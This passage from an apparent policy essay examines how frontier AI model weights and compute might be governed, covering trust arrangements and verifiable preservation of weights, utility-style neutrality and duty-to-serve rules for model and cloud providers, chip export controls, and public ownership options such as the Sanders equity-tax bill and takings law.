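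If a company that owns its weights goes bankrupt, its creditors can have them sold, perhaps to the highest bidder, and a veto that the trustees hold only by contract may not survive. Creditors generally cannot reach property that a bankrupt company holds only as a trustee. A founder who fears a forced sale therefore has a good reason to transfer the rights in the weights to the trust from the start, with the company as its licensee. The trust's terms could then name a successor to receive the weights and set aside enough money to store them securely while nobody runs them.

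### The duty to preserve weights

Trustees must protect trust property from loss as well as theft. For weights, preventing loss mostly means not deleting them, because deletion, like release, cannot be undone. Researchers need old models to study how behaviour changes between versions. A court may want to test the model that gave harmful advice rather than its successor. Some people also think models might have interests of their own, which would be another reason not to destroy them.

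A duty to preserve weights matters mainly for closed models, where one company can delete the only copies. Open weights need little such protection because thousands of people hold copies. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Sam Altman said earlier that year that OpenAI would keep GPT-4's weights on a hard drive for future historians. Outsiders have no way to check these owners' promises. Anthropic's promise would also end if the company closed, when the weights would be most at risk.

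By one estimate, storing a file of several terabytes costs a few hundred dollars a year, or about $10,000 over thirty years with spare copies. That is far less than a thousandth of the cost of training a frontier model.

An August 2026 proposal for "proof of retention" would let anyone check that a developer still has the file, using established cryptography. A simple version works like this:

1. The developer cuts the file into pieces and computes a short fingerprint of each. It combines the fingerprints in pairs, again and again, until one remains, and registers that one publicly.
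2. Every few months, a public source of random numbers selects some of the pieces.
3. The developer answers with data that it could produce only if it still had those pieces, and anyone can check the answer against the registered fingerprint.

If a fraction *f* of the pieces is missing and the check selects *k* pieces at random, the chance of catching the loss is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ. With 1 percent missing, checking 460 pieces gives a 99 percent chance. The same check would usually miss a loss of one piece in ten thousand, so practical schemes store the file with redundancy that lets the developer rebuild small gaps. More advanced versions also hide the contents of the selected pieces, so a check would not leak any of the model.

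The proposal's main advantage is that it creates no new copies of the weights. Under escrow, the usual alternative, an outsider stores a duplicate, which gives thieves another target. The proposal's main weakness is that a developer could register the fingerprint of a file of zeros and comply by keeping that file. An auditor with access to the real model would have to confirm at registration that the fingerprint belongs to the model customers are using.

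A valid proof would also show only that the file exists today. It can't stop the developer from deleting the file later, or keep the servers running if the developer goes bankrupt. Preserving the weights in those cases requires someone other than the developer to hold a copy, and a trust is one of the few arrangements that could keep that copy sealed. Storing one encrypted copy in a secure vault, with the key divided among several trustees, would add some risk of theft, but the weights' survival would no longer depend on a single company.

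The duty to preserve has limits. A court can order a developer to stop storing particular works in its model, as the Munich court did with Suno, and trustees would have to obey. Trustees might also conclude that a model is so dangerous, and its storage so insecure, that deleting it is prudent. Because deletion is irreversible, the trust's terms should require a unanimous vote and outside advice before anyone destroys the last copy.

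## Regulating privately owned models and compute as public utilities

A legislature can leave a company in control of its model's weights, rather than transfer control to a trust, and regulate how the company treats the people who depend on it, as governments have long done with railways, telephone networks and electricity suppliers. The company keeps the only copies of the weights but loses some of its freedom to choose customers, set prices and favour its own products.

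### The case for treating AI as infrastructure

Sitaraman and Narechania set out the basic argument in *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research centre. People want AI models and computing power mainly as inputs to something else, such as a legal search tool or a hospital's booking system. Both cost a great deal to build but little to supply to one more customer.

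If a model costs *F* to build and *c* per unit to serve, the average cost per unit is *F*/*q* + *c*, which falls as the number of units sold, *q*, grows. Three companies that each spend $2 billion on equivalent models spend $6 billion in total, when one model could have served everyone. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than several can. Governments have often preferred to license and regulate such a firm, since competitors may bankrupt each other building duplicate networks, as American railways did.

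The market for access to AI models is fairly concentrated. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) cites estimates by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic received 40 percent of business spending on model access in 2025, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which is a reason for some caution about its estimates. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026), also citing Menlo, puts total payments for access at over $37 billion in 2025. That total probably includes other AI products, because Menlo's mid-2025 estimate for model access was $8.4 billion.

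Those developers depend in turn on a few suppliers of computing power. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67 percent of the $143 billion that businesses spent on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026 (Haranas 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*). Spending rose to $168 billion in the third quarter, when Anthropic and SpaceX joined the ten largest suppliers for the first time (Haranas 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*). Ramzanali (2025), in *How to Regulate the Cloud*, puts the market share of the three largest American banks at 35 percent and that of the three largest airlines at 63 percent. He also estimates that the three cloud companies run about six in ten of the world's AI data centres. Further up the supply chain, Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them.

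Some suppliers also own stakes in others. Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Amazon and Google, which sell their own models, have invested in Anthropic. A start-up may therefore buy from a company that competes with it and has a stake in its rivals.

The argument for utility regulation is weaker for models than for clouds. OpenAI has lost market share since the end of 2023, when it had half the market for model access, so customers evidently can switch. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that a series of temporary monopolists could still do lasting damage, since a short lead in a fast-moving field may let a company capture the next market too. But several firms have paid the fixed cost of a frontier model, and open models are about three months behind, so the market looks more like an oligopoly whose customers switch readily than a natural monopoly. Cloud market shares,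 by contrast, change by only a few percentage points a year, and switching clouds is slow and expensive for a business.

### Equal treatment of customers

In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf, a start-up whose software writes code using other companies' models. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it was ending the company's direct access to some Claude models. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also sold a competing tool, Claude Code. Windsurf lost some users but survived, and OpenAI never completed the purchase.

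Ramzanali and Rajan propose a neutrality rule to prevent this. A provider could not discriminate unjustly or unreasonably among "similarly situated" customers in price, speed, reliability or access to new versions, and its own products would count as customers. It could still sell faster service at a higher price, provided that anyone could buy it. Their sample bill adds some specific duties:

- The provider may not give its affiliates priority when computing power is short.
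- It may not charge customers for switching to another model or for using several at once.
- It may not use confidential information about a customer's app to compete with that app.
- It must publish its prices and its policies on refusing service.

English courts applied a similar duty to innkeepers in the fourteenth century, and Congress applied one to railways in 1887. The proposed wording closely follows the US Communications Act of 1934.

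Ramzanali and Rajan say their rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. It probably would have, but the bill doesn't define "similarly situated", so Anthropic could have argued that a company about to join OpenAI differs from an independent one, since it might pass on what it learns or use Claude's answers to train a rival model. A legislator who wants the rule to cover such cases should state that a customer's ownership is not in itself a relevant difference.

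The bill also covers too much. Its definition of a foundation model would include almost any software that uses statistics to produce an output, and the bill sets no minimum size. A two-person firm hosting Kimi K3 would have the same obligations as OpenAI, though the argument for neutrality rests on the power of a few large suppliers. A revenue threshold would solve this by exempting small firms.

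The European Union's Digital Markets Act already forbids designated "gatekeepers" to favour their own services. Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company are gatekeepers for other services, but by early 2026 none had been designated for cloud computing, even though the Act lists it. Manganelli (2026), in *Gatekeepers in the Cloud*, attributes this to the Act being designed for platforms that connect two groups of users, which clouds do not do. Ramzanali and Wheeler report that by May the European Commission had also decided not to extend the Act to generative AI.

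### Price rules

Equal treatment requires some control of prices, because a company could otherwise admit its rivals but charge everyone a price that only its own subsidiary could afford. The mildest remedy is publishing one price list, which would end the private discounts that, according to Ramzanali, large customers negotiate in the cloud market. But a developer may sell its own coding tool for a flat monthly fee while its competitors pay for every token. A regulator would then need the developer's internal accounts to tell whether it charges its own tool as much for the model as it charges competitors.

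Regulators of electricity companies often go further and set the price. The usual formula allows the company to collect

*R* = *O* + *D* + *rB*

where *O* is its operating cost, *D* is the year's share of the cost of its equipment, *B* is the capital still invested, and *r* is a fair rate of return. Suppose a model cost $2 billion to build, costs $1 billion a year to run, and earns an allowed return of 10 percent. If the regulator expects it to last three years, the company may collect about $1.87 billion in the first year. If the regulator expects one year, the figure is $3.2 billion. Spread over 500 trillion tokens, that is $3.73 or $6.40 per million, so the price depends mostly on a guess about when the model will become obsolete.

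Power stations last for decades, so the same guess matters much less for them. A frontier model might lose its lead before the hearing on its price ended. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson also showed in 1962 that, under this formula, a firm gains by investing more than it needs to if its allowed return exceeds its cost of capital. Price-setting therefore seems a poor fit for models, at least while customers have other suppliers. It would work better for data centres, which last longer and have costs that are easier to check.

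### A duty to serve

A neutral provider could still withdraw a model from all its customers on five days' notice. A duty to serve would require it to accept every eligible customer at the published price, and to give long notice or get the regulator's consent before ending a service. This duty comes closest to giving dependent users what they can reasonably claim, which is secure access without a right to the weights. It would not have helped them in June 2026, when Anthropic switched off two models because of a government order, unless the law had also bound the government.

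An electricity company can meet a duty to serve by building enough power stations, but a model provider may be unable to buy enough chips at any price. The Federal Trade Commission found that one large cloud company had put a start-up behind a favoured AI developer in the queue for leading chips. A duty to serve would need a rule for such shortages, such as cutting everyone's allowance by the same proportion, with exceptions for hospitals and emergency services.

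Governments have often combined a duty to serve with limits on who may enter the market. Sitaraman and Narechania explain that competitors would otherwise take the city customers, who are cheap to serve, and leave the regulated company with the expensive ones in the countryside. AI has much less of this problem because rural and urban customers cost about the same to serve, so a duty to serve gives legislators little reason to keep new developers out.

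### Separating models from applications

Structural separation bars a company from operating in two linked markets. Applied to models, it would make Anthropic sell off Claude Code and OpenAI sell off ChatGPT. Applied to clouds, it would make Amazon, Microsoft and Google give up either their data centres or their models. Its main advantage is that a regulator only has to check which businesses a company is in, not whether it treated each customer fairly.

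Vanderbilt's researchers recommend separation for clouds in the 2025 report and the milder neutrality rule for models in the 2026 one. A March 2026 white paper, *After the AI Crash*, goes further but is meant for the aftermath of a financial collapse. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* summarises that paper and mentions "a Glass-Steagall for AI", a reference to the 1933 law that separated ordinary banking from securities dealing. The Open Markets Institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons* also proposes making the big technology companies sell their cloud businesses, under a dedicated regulator. The American Action Forum's *Dark Clouds Ahead* warns against this, arguing that integrated firms save their customers money and that existing antitrust law can deal with particular abuses.

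Separation makes more sense for clouds than for models because the boundary between a cloud and the applications that run on it is fairly clear. A chatbot is little more than a model with a text box, and a model that can write and run programs by itself does much of what a coding application does. Forcing developers to sell their applications would also take away income and user feedback that they use to improve their models. For models, a neutrality rule is the better starting point, with separation reserved for companies that repeatedly break it.

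### Interoperability

Telephone companies had to let customers keep their numbers when they switched providers, which made switching much easier. The equivalent for cloud providers would be common technical standards and an end to high fees for moving data out. For models it would be a common format for requests, so that a business could replace one model with another without rewriting its software.

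Interoperability does not let customers of closed models take the weights with them. A customer that has fine-tuned a closed model, as Windsurf had with its default Anthropic model, can take its training examples to another supplier but not the resulting model. Sitaraman and Narechania also suggest requiring competitors to improve a shared model through federated learning, in which each participant trains the model on its own data and sends back only the changes. But participants normally need a copy of the model to train it, so applying this rule to a closed frontier model would distribute its weights and create the same leak risks that a consortium faces.

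### Why compute can matter more than the weights

A company with chips can download K3's weights, but the weights are of little use without chips. Chips are also much easier to control than weights because they are physical objects from a few factories, they wear out, and nobody can copy them.

Chinese companies could not buy advanced chips freely, but they could rent them in other countries. The US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, set out in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. A data centre already doing this has 90 days to get a licence or face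 future export restrictions. Shops and social networks may still rent chips to recommend products and posts.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres that work together as one system count as one. An H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Hyperstack ran K3 on 32, so a Chinese company could run more than twenty copies without reaching the limit. The rule therefore does little to stop anyone from using a model they already have. It mainly hinders companies that want to train a new model or serve millions of customers, and the Bureau says its target is training.

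The same rule abolished the special export category for model weights, which was part of the January 2025 rule that the government had already dropped in practice. The government therefore formally gave up its general control over weights on the same day it tightened control over hardware. It can still issue orders about particular models, as it did to Anthropic in June, but its standing policy is to control hardware, which it can track.

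Control of compute has gaps too. Exporters are liable only for what they know, and a customer may hide its owners or divide its work among unconnected data centres. Small models run on ordinary computers. The rule also gives a government considerable power over everyone who rents chips, which should worry people who share Friedman's concern about the paper mills. The law should at least state the grounds for cutting off anyone's access to computing power, and let them appeal.

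Utility rules for clouds could do more for users of open weights than any new legal right to the weights. A company that builds its business on K3 keeps its copy of the model but can still lose access to the servers that run it. If Amazon, Microsoft and Google had to rent chips to every customer on equal terms, even to run a competitor's model, the company would have most of the independence that open weights are supposed to provide.

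### Serving everyone and refusing dangerous users

A telephone company need not ask what its customers intend to say because it only carries their words, but a model provider does part of the work itself. If someone asks for help attacking a hospital's computers, the provider's duty of care requires it to refuse, while a simple duty to serve would require it to answer.

One proposed solution is to check who customers are, as banks must. Ramzanali wants such "know-your-customer" rules for cloud providers, and Sitaraman and Narechania would make them a condition of a licence. A January US rule (Federal Register, 2026) already makes some chip exports conditional on the buyer rigorously screening remote users. Identity checks work well against companies on a sanctions list, and they might also have let Hugging Face use closed models during its emergency.

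Checks on applicants work less well against people who lie or have no record. People who distilled Anthropic's models gained access through false accounts, and illegal resellers exist to defeat such checks. Checks also reject harmless people. Suppose that 10 of a million applicants are dangerous, and that a check catches nine of them but rejects 1 percent of the others. It turns away about 10,000 harmless people to stop nine dangerous ones. In an open market, many of the harmless people rejected could go to another provider, but if a few regulated providers share one blacklist, they may have nowhere to go.

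The other solution is a neutral safety exclusion, which depends on the request and applies to every customer. A provider that refuses everyone instructions for making a virus more infectious isn't discriminating. Four cases show how far this gets:

| Customer | Does a neutral exclusion justify refusal? |
|---|---|
| A coding start-up that a rival is about to buy | No, since the provider's reason is commercial |
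| A distiller using false names | Yes, because of the fraud |
| A rival that openly buys millions of answers | Unclear, since it may be testing its own product or training on the answers |
| A security firm that competes with the provider and wants its strongest hacking model | Unclear, since the safety reason and the commercial reason coincide |

The last case is the hardest, and it is plausible because Anthropic and OpenAI choose which firms get early access to their best hacking models, and both would be natural suppliers of security products. A neutrality rule can't let the provider be the only judge of its own motives. It could require the provider to publish its criteria for access to dangerous abilities and apply them to its own teams, and it could give an independent reviewer a few days to hear complaints. The provider should be able to refuse access during the review, because it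 can compensate a wrongly refused customer but can't take back help it gave to an attacker. The published criteria shouldn't be so detailed that they show attackers what to avoid.

Ramzanali and Rajan clearly intend to let providers refuse service on safety grounds, and they list fraud and security risks among the exceptions. But the wording of their sample bill doesn't quite achieve this. Under the relevant clause, nothing in the law shall "require" a provider to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". Read literally, this excuses a provider from protecting people but doesn't permit it to refuse anyone, so the provider would have to argue that its refusal was reasonable. Congress should replace the clause with an express right to refuse service on stated safety grounds.

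With these additions, the two duties are mostly compatible. A provider would have to offer ordinary service to everyone who passes a light check, but access to its models' dangerous abilities only to those who meet stricter conditions. The duties still conflict where safety and commercial advantage both favor refusing service. In those cases the outcome depends on how good the reviewer is.

### What access rules leave out

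In *Public Utility for What?*, Julie Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown University, criticizes the whole approach of regulating AI models as public utilities, because even a perfectly neutral provider might be selling a bad model to everyone. She argues that utility law deals well with who gets a service and at what price, but largely leaves the company to decide how to build the system and what goes into it.

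Her examples come from electricity and water. Rules on rates and access can ensure that every household has power without determining whether it comes from coal or wind, and that every household has water even as the aquifer empties. American governments had to deal with pollution through separate laws, such as the Clean Air Act.

Training data is the neglected input in AI. Cohen argues that it is why language models often present invented facts as true and produce antisocial content. Much of the data comes from online platforms that companies designed to track people and hold their attention. In her view, a rule that gives every start-up equal access to such a model spreads its faults to all of them. She also warns that cheaper access to large data centres could make everyone more dependent on these energy-intensive facilities.

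Cohen is right about the gap, though the cause of the faults is less certain than she suggests, since developers also shape behaviour heavily after the first stage of training. Neutrality rules are still useful, just as regulating electricity prices was still useful after the Clean Air Act, but utility rules need a companion law on how developers build models. Sitaraman and Narechania partly meet this need by suggesting licences for models that pose serious risks to health or safety, somewhat like the approval of medical devices. Regulators can test the finished model before licensing it, but Cohen also wants rules on the training data, beginning with disclosure of how companies assemble it.

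### Who would control the regulator

Regulated companies have often gained influence over the agencies that supervise them. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president against trying to abolish the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because it could be made "of great use to the railroads". The economist George Stigler developed a theory of this pattern in 1971. A rule matters far more to the few companies it regulates than to each of their millions of customers, so the companies work much harder to shape it.

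Cohen gives a modern example from energy and water, where some of the loudest opposition to cleaner systems has come from established companies that the existing regulations protect. AI developers would have further advantages, because they know much more than any agency about what their models cost and can do, and they can hire the agency's best staff. Nvidia's part in getting open models exempted from the White House's safety review suggests that the industry already lobbies effectively.

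This is a reason to choose among the tools, not to reject them all. Licences that limit entry are the most dangerous, since established developers could use them to keep out a newcomer like Moonshot or an open project. Price-setting is almost as bad because the regulator has to rely on the company's own figures. Rules that make companies publish their prices or stay out of certain businesses leave a regulator much less to decide, and customers can see for themselves whether a company complies. A neutrality rule falls in between, but a legislature could let customers like Windsurf sue under it, so enforcement wouldn't depend on an agency the companies had won over.

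## Bringing models into public ownership

A government that doubts it can regulate AI companies could own some of the models instead. It could build a model, take shares in a private developer, or take over a developer or its weights. These options differ greatly in cost and in the rights they give the public over the weights.

| Route | Query (access) | Copy (withdrawal) | Modify and set safeguards (management) | Shut others out (exclusion) | Transfer (alienation) |
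|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building a public model | Whomever the law admits | The public body | The public body | The public body, until it publishes the weights | The public body, under its rules |
| Holding shares in a developer | No right | No right | Only through directors | Only through directors | A vote on selling the company |
| Taking over a developer | Whomever the law admits | The state-owned company | The state-owned company | The state-owned company | The government |
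| Taking a copy of the weights | Whomever the law admits | The government | The government, for its own copy | The government and the company, each for its own copy | The government, for its own copy |

In every row, officials exercise the rights on the public's behalf. An individual citizen gets at most permission to query the model and a vote at the next election.

### Four approaches to public AI

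A public option is a publicly provided service that exists alongside private ones, as a public library exists alongside bookshops. In AI the service could be a model, but it could also be chips, a cloud or an application. Sitaraman and Parek (2025), in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, compared the plans of nine governments and found four approaches:

- In outsourced provision, a government obtains computing power or models from companies. India arranged access to more than 18,000 chips from ten firms, which keep the hardware and offer a discount for 36 months.
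- In networked collaboration, it pays universities and research institutes to work together. New York State funds a shared computing centre called Empire AI and put it in Buffalo, where hydropower is plentiful.
- In state-corporate fusion, it owns or invests in the companies, as China and the United Arab Emirates do.
- With a public option, it builds and runs the service itself. Japan has a public cloud, ABCI, that companies as well as researchers may use.

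Much of this activity gives the public no rights over any weights. Outsourcing is quick, but the companies keep what they own, and Sitaraman and Parek warn that a government that always outsources loses the knowledge it needs to buy well. State-corporate fusion gives political leaders influence over developers, but members of the Emirati royal families both head government agencies and invest in AI, so outsiders can hardly tell public purpose from private gain.

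### What public projects have delivered

Switzerland has gone furthest in building a general model with public institutions. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre published Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, excluded websites that had opted out of AI training, and released the weights, code and data recipe under a permissive licence.

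The Swiss public held all five rights over Apertus until its release. After that, Swiss taxpayers had the same rights over the weights as anyone else, and the universities kept only the power to decide what the next version would be like. Publication was a reasonable choice for a model well behind the frontier. Public money can create open access, but a government that wants to keep control of a model has to keep its weights closed.

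The American projects mainly offer computing power. In 2023, a federal task force proposed the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which would cost $2.6 billion over six years. The pilot began the next year without that money and, according to Sitaraman and Parek, relied mostly on donations. Amazon's cloud business provided computing power, and OpenAI and Anthropic provided access to models. Researchers gained tools they could not otherwise afford, but the donors kept the weights and could expect the researchers to get used to their products.

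California's CalCompute is at an earlier stage. A 2025 state law, SB 53, requires a consortium to design a public computing cluster and report by 1 January 2027, and the project depends on funding from the legislature.

### How far public budgets go

The developers of Apertus, the Swiss model, estimate that training its larger version took about 6 million chip-hours. That would cost about $12 million at $2 an hour, the price of an H100 in Hyperstack's test of Kimi K3. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projected that the leading training run would cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028. The 2026 figure is about ninety times the one for Apertus, though neither covers all the research and failed experiments that precede a final run.

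Apertus's abilities reflect that budget. It was roughly level with Llama 3, which Meta published in spring 2024, so it came out nearly a year and a half behind the open models of its day. K3 has 40 times as many weights as Apertus.

Britain spent £500 million on the first stage of its public research computers, while American companies expected to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. To stay near the frontier, a public programme would have to produce a new model every few months. It would also have to survive changes of government, and in Britain funding cuts followed the 2024 election.

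### Staff and speed

Money may not be the main obstacle. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Glenn Lockwood, who moved from government supercomputing to the AI industry, criticises an earlier Vanderbilt paper for assuming that a government can hire experts just by spending more. He thinks experts also want a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best performers, and will leave if they find these elsewhere. He adds that six months is a short time for a government but "an eternity in the AI industry". He also objects that advocates of public AI talk about applications such as better veterans' services, although most of the cost is in the underlying data centres and models.

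Lockwood's examples suggest a partial solution to the staffing problem. A contractor, UT-Battelle, runs the Oak Ridge National Laboratory for the US Department of Energy, and companies such as IBM build its computers. A government could likewise own a model and hire a contractor to run it, without employing everyone who works on it. The government would still have to pay the contractor enough to compete for the same few thousand engineers.

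His criticism applies most strongly to governments that want to match OpenAI. Sitaraman and Parek describe public models with narrower aims, such as the UAE's Falcon, which serves Arabic speakers, and AuroraGPT, an American assistant for scientists. Apertus's training data included text in Romansh, a language with about 60,000 speakers and little commercial appeal. A model that answers tax questions in Romansh doesn't need hacking skills and probably shouldn't have them.

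Moonshot gives away a better model than a modest public one would be, so for most public services, hosting and fine-tuning an open model would be a better use of money than training one. Training a public model makes sense where officials need to know what went into it, or fear that Beijing will stop Chinese companies from publishing theirs. It also keeps some people in public service who understand how models work, which would help any regulator.

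### Half the shares

Buying or building models leaves the ownership of private developers unchanged, whereas Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of each company. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the US Senate on 18 June 2026, would impose a tax that companies must pay in their own stock, on the argument that AI draws on everyone's writing. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would issue 100 new ones to the Treasury, so existing owners would keep their shares but own half as much of the company.

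The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, so even the Swiss model Apertus, at 6.3 × 10²⁴, comes fairly close to the threshold. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from AI within 90 days, whereas AT&T took about two years to carry out its agreed break-up in the 1980s.

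This scope explains the fund's size, which *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders) puts at $7 trillion. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, and in June the Associated Press reported a valuation of $965 billion for Anthropic. Half of the two companies' combined value is about $0.9 trillion, so most of the fund's value would have to come from chip makers, cloud companies and the AI divisions of larger firms. Much of the fund would therefore consist of assets other than frontier weights.

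The bill would let Congress spend 5 percent of the fund's value each year. For a $7 trillion fund, that is $350 billion, or roughly $1,020 for each of about 342 million Americans. Raising that much cash would be difficult. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) quotes Sanders as expecting it to come from dividends. Private shareholders would receive the same dividend per share, so the companies would have to pay out a total of $700 billion a year. Anthropic's entire revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. Munis (2026), in *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*, pointed out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was profitable when Sanders presented the plan.

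The fund could sell shares instead. Roll Call reported that it could not, but the bill's text only prevents payouts from requiring a sale. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, two law professors whose proposal inspired the bill, suggest regular sales in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* and think these would not weaken the fund's influence. Sales would eventually weaken it, though, because a fund that sold 5 percent of its holding every year would own about 30 percent of each company after ten years.

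Sanders calls the tax one-time, but the company would owe the Treasury a matching share whenever it issued new stock, including stock for employees. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, half of it belonging to the fund, and raises $10 billion from new investors. The company is now worth $110 billion. The fund must hold half of that, $55 billion, and the new investors hold $10 billion, which leaves the original private owners with $45 billion, down from $50 billion. They would gain only if each dollar raised added more than two dollars to the company's value. Lenders receive no shares, so the rule would push developers, who need enormous sums for chips, towards debt.

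### What a shareholder can decide about weights

Under Delaware law, which governs most large American companies, the directors run the business. Shareholders elect them and vote on mergers, charter amendments and the sale of substantially all the assets. Shareholders may also inspect some company records, but holding shares does not entitle them to query the model or copy its weights.

Shareholders might get to vote on a sale of the exclusive rights in a company's only valuable model, because it could count as selling substantially all the company's assets. Publishing the weights is irreversible but is not a sale, so a board could do it without asking the shareholders. A shareholder who wants to prevent or force publication has to elect directors who agree.

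Sanders's bill deals with this by giving the votes to an Independent Commission for Democratic AI. Its seven members would serve five-year terms, and no more than four could come from one party. They could not hold a stake in an AI company, or work for one in the five years after leaving the commission. The commission would have to elect as many directors as its shares allow. Those directors could put public safety, workers' welfare and other goals listed in the bill ahead of profit without being liable to other shareholders.

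Holding exactly half the votes in an ordinary company could amount to control. Many small shareholders never vote, so a holder of 50 percent would usually win every contested board seat unless the private owners voted as a block.

Anthropic would be a stranger case because its trustees elect most of the directors through a single Class T share. The tax applies proportionally to every class of shares, so on a literal reading Anthropic would have to issue a second Class T share to the Treasury. The trustees and the commission would then have equal votes for those seats, and either could block the other from filling them. A legislator who wants to preserve such trusts should say so in the text or exempt shares that carry no right to profits.

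The commission's independence is also less secure than its supporters suggest. Bearer-Friend and Polcz compare it to the Federal Reserve, but the president would choose its members from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, with none from the minority leaders. The president could dismiss members only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct, but the Supreme Court struck down a similar protection for the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in *Seila Law* (2020).

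One agency would choose directors for competing companies. The bill forbids the commission to use its votes in ways that coordinate how those companies compete. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this rule when every representative has the same goals. The rule could also block a common policy of holding back dangerous models, since that too would coordinate competitors. An exception for safety would solve that problem.

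The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) listed no further action by mid-August. Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and it lapses when that Congress ends in January 2027.

### Donated shares

President Trump has discussed a voluntary version. Semafor's *Inside Altman's pitch on government AI stake* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI first offered the administration equity in 2025 and imagined a cross between Alaska's oil fund, which pays residents a dividend, and Trump Accounts, the government's investment accounts for children. *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, while Commerce Secretary Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund.

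By July the talks were about a 5 percent government stake in OpenAI, and the company hoped other laboratories would give the same share. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not said they would. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary.

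At a valuation of $852 billion, 5 percent of OpenAI is worth about $43 billion, or $125 per American. Spending 5 percent of that each year would give everyone about $6. The donation would provide very little income and even less control, because Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect any such shares to carry no votes. They call the arrangement a form of bribery, in which companies give stock and the government delays regulation. The charge of bribery goes beyond the evidence, but a company can reasonably expect something in return for $43 billion, and the public might never learn what it received.

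Existing federal stakes give some reason for the suspicion. Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) reports that the government took 9.9 percent of Intel and, in that deal, dropped the clawback and profit-sharing terms attached to an earlier grant. Its stakes in privately held companies do not appear in public securities filings. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* quotes Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute, who objects to any federal stake because the government also buys from these companies, taxes them and investigates them. Whatever its size, a stake should come with published terms, and the officials who hold it should not decide whether a model may be released.

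### Taking over a company or a model

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution allows the government to take private property only for public use and with "just compensation". The public-use condition is easy to meet, and a public AI service would surely qualify. In *Kelo v. New London* (2005), the Supreme Court let a city take people's homes for a private development because the city expected the project to help the local economy.

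The president could not order a takeover alone. Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952) the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress.

Compensation is normally the market value, which is what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller on the day of the taking. If OpenAI is valued at $852 billion and Anthropic at the $1.5 trillion that Reuters expected, buying both would cost about $2.4 trillion, or nearly half of what the federal government collects in a year. The government would also need the staff to stay. OpenAI's employees forced the return of a dismissed chief executive in 2023, and they would be free to leave a nationalised company.

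Other countries may pay less for the companies they nationalise. In *Lithgow v. United Kingdom* (1986), the European Court of Human Rights upheld Britain's compensation for nationalised shipbuilders and aircraft makers, although the former owners argued that it fell far below what the companies were worth. The court accepted that a large economic reform may justify paying less than full market value.

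### Whether a tax paid in shares is a taking

Under the Sanders bill, the government would acquire half of these companies without compensation, so the bill's legality depends on whether a court accepts that it is a tax. Taxes are not takings, and Congress has wide power to impose them. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that Congress can collect a tax in stock, relying on a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect one in oyster shells, which the state used to rebuild the oyster beds.

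Two features of that case, *Leonard & Leonard v. Earle*, make it a weaker precedent than they suggest. Maryland asked for 10 percent of the shells or their value in money, while the Sanders bill has no cash alternative. The oysters had also belonged to the state before anyone harvested them. The Supreme Court stressed this in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), when it held that the federal government could not make raisin growers hand over part of their crop without paying. Unlike the oysters, the raisins were private property from the start.

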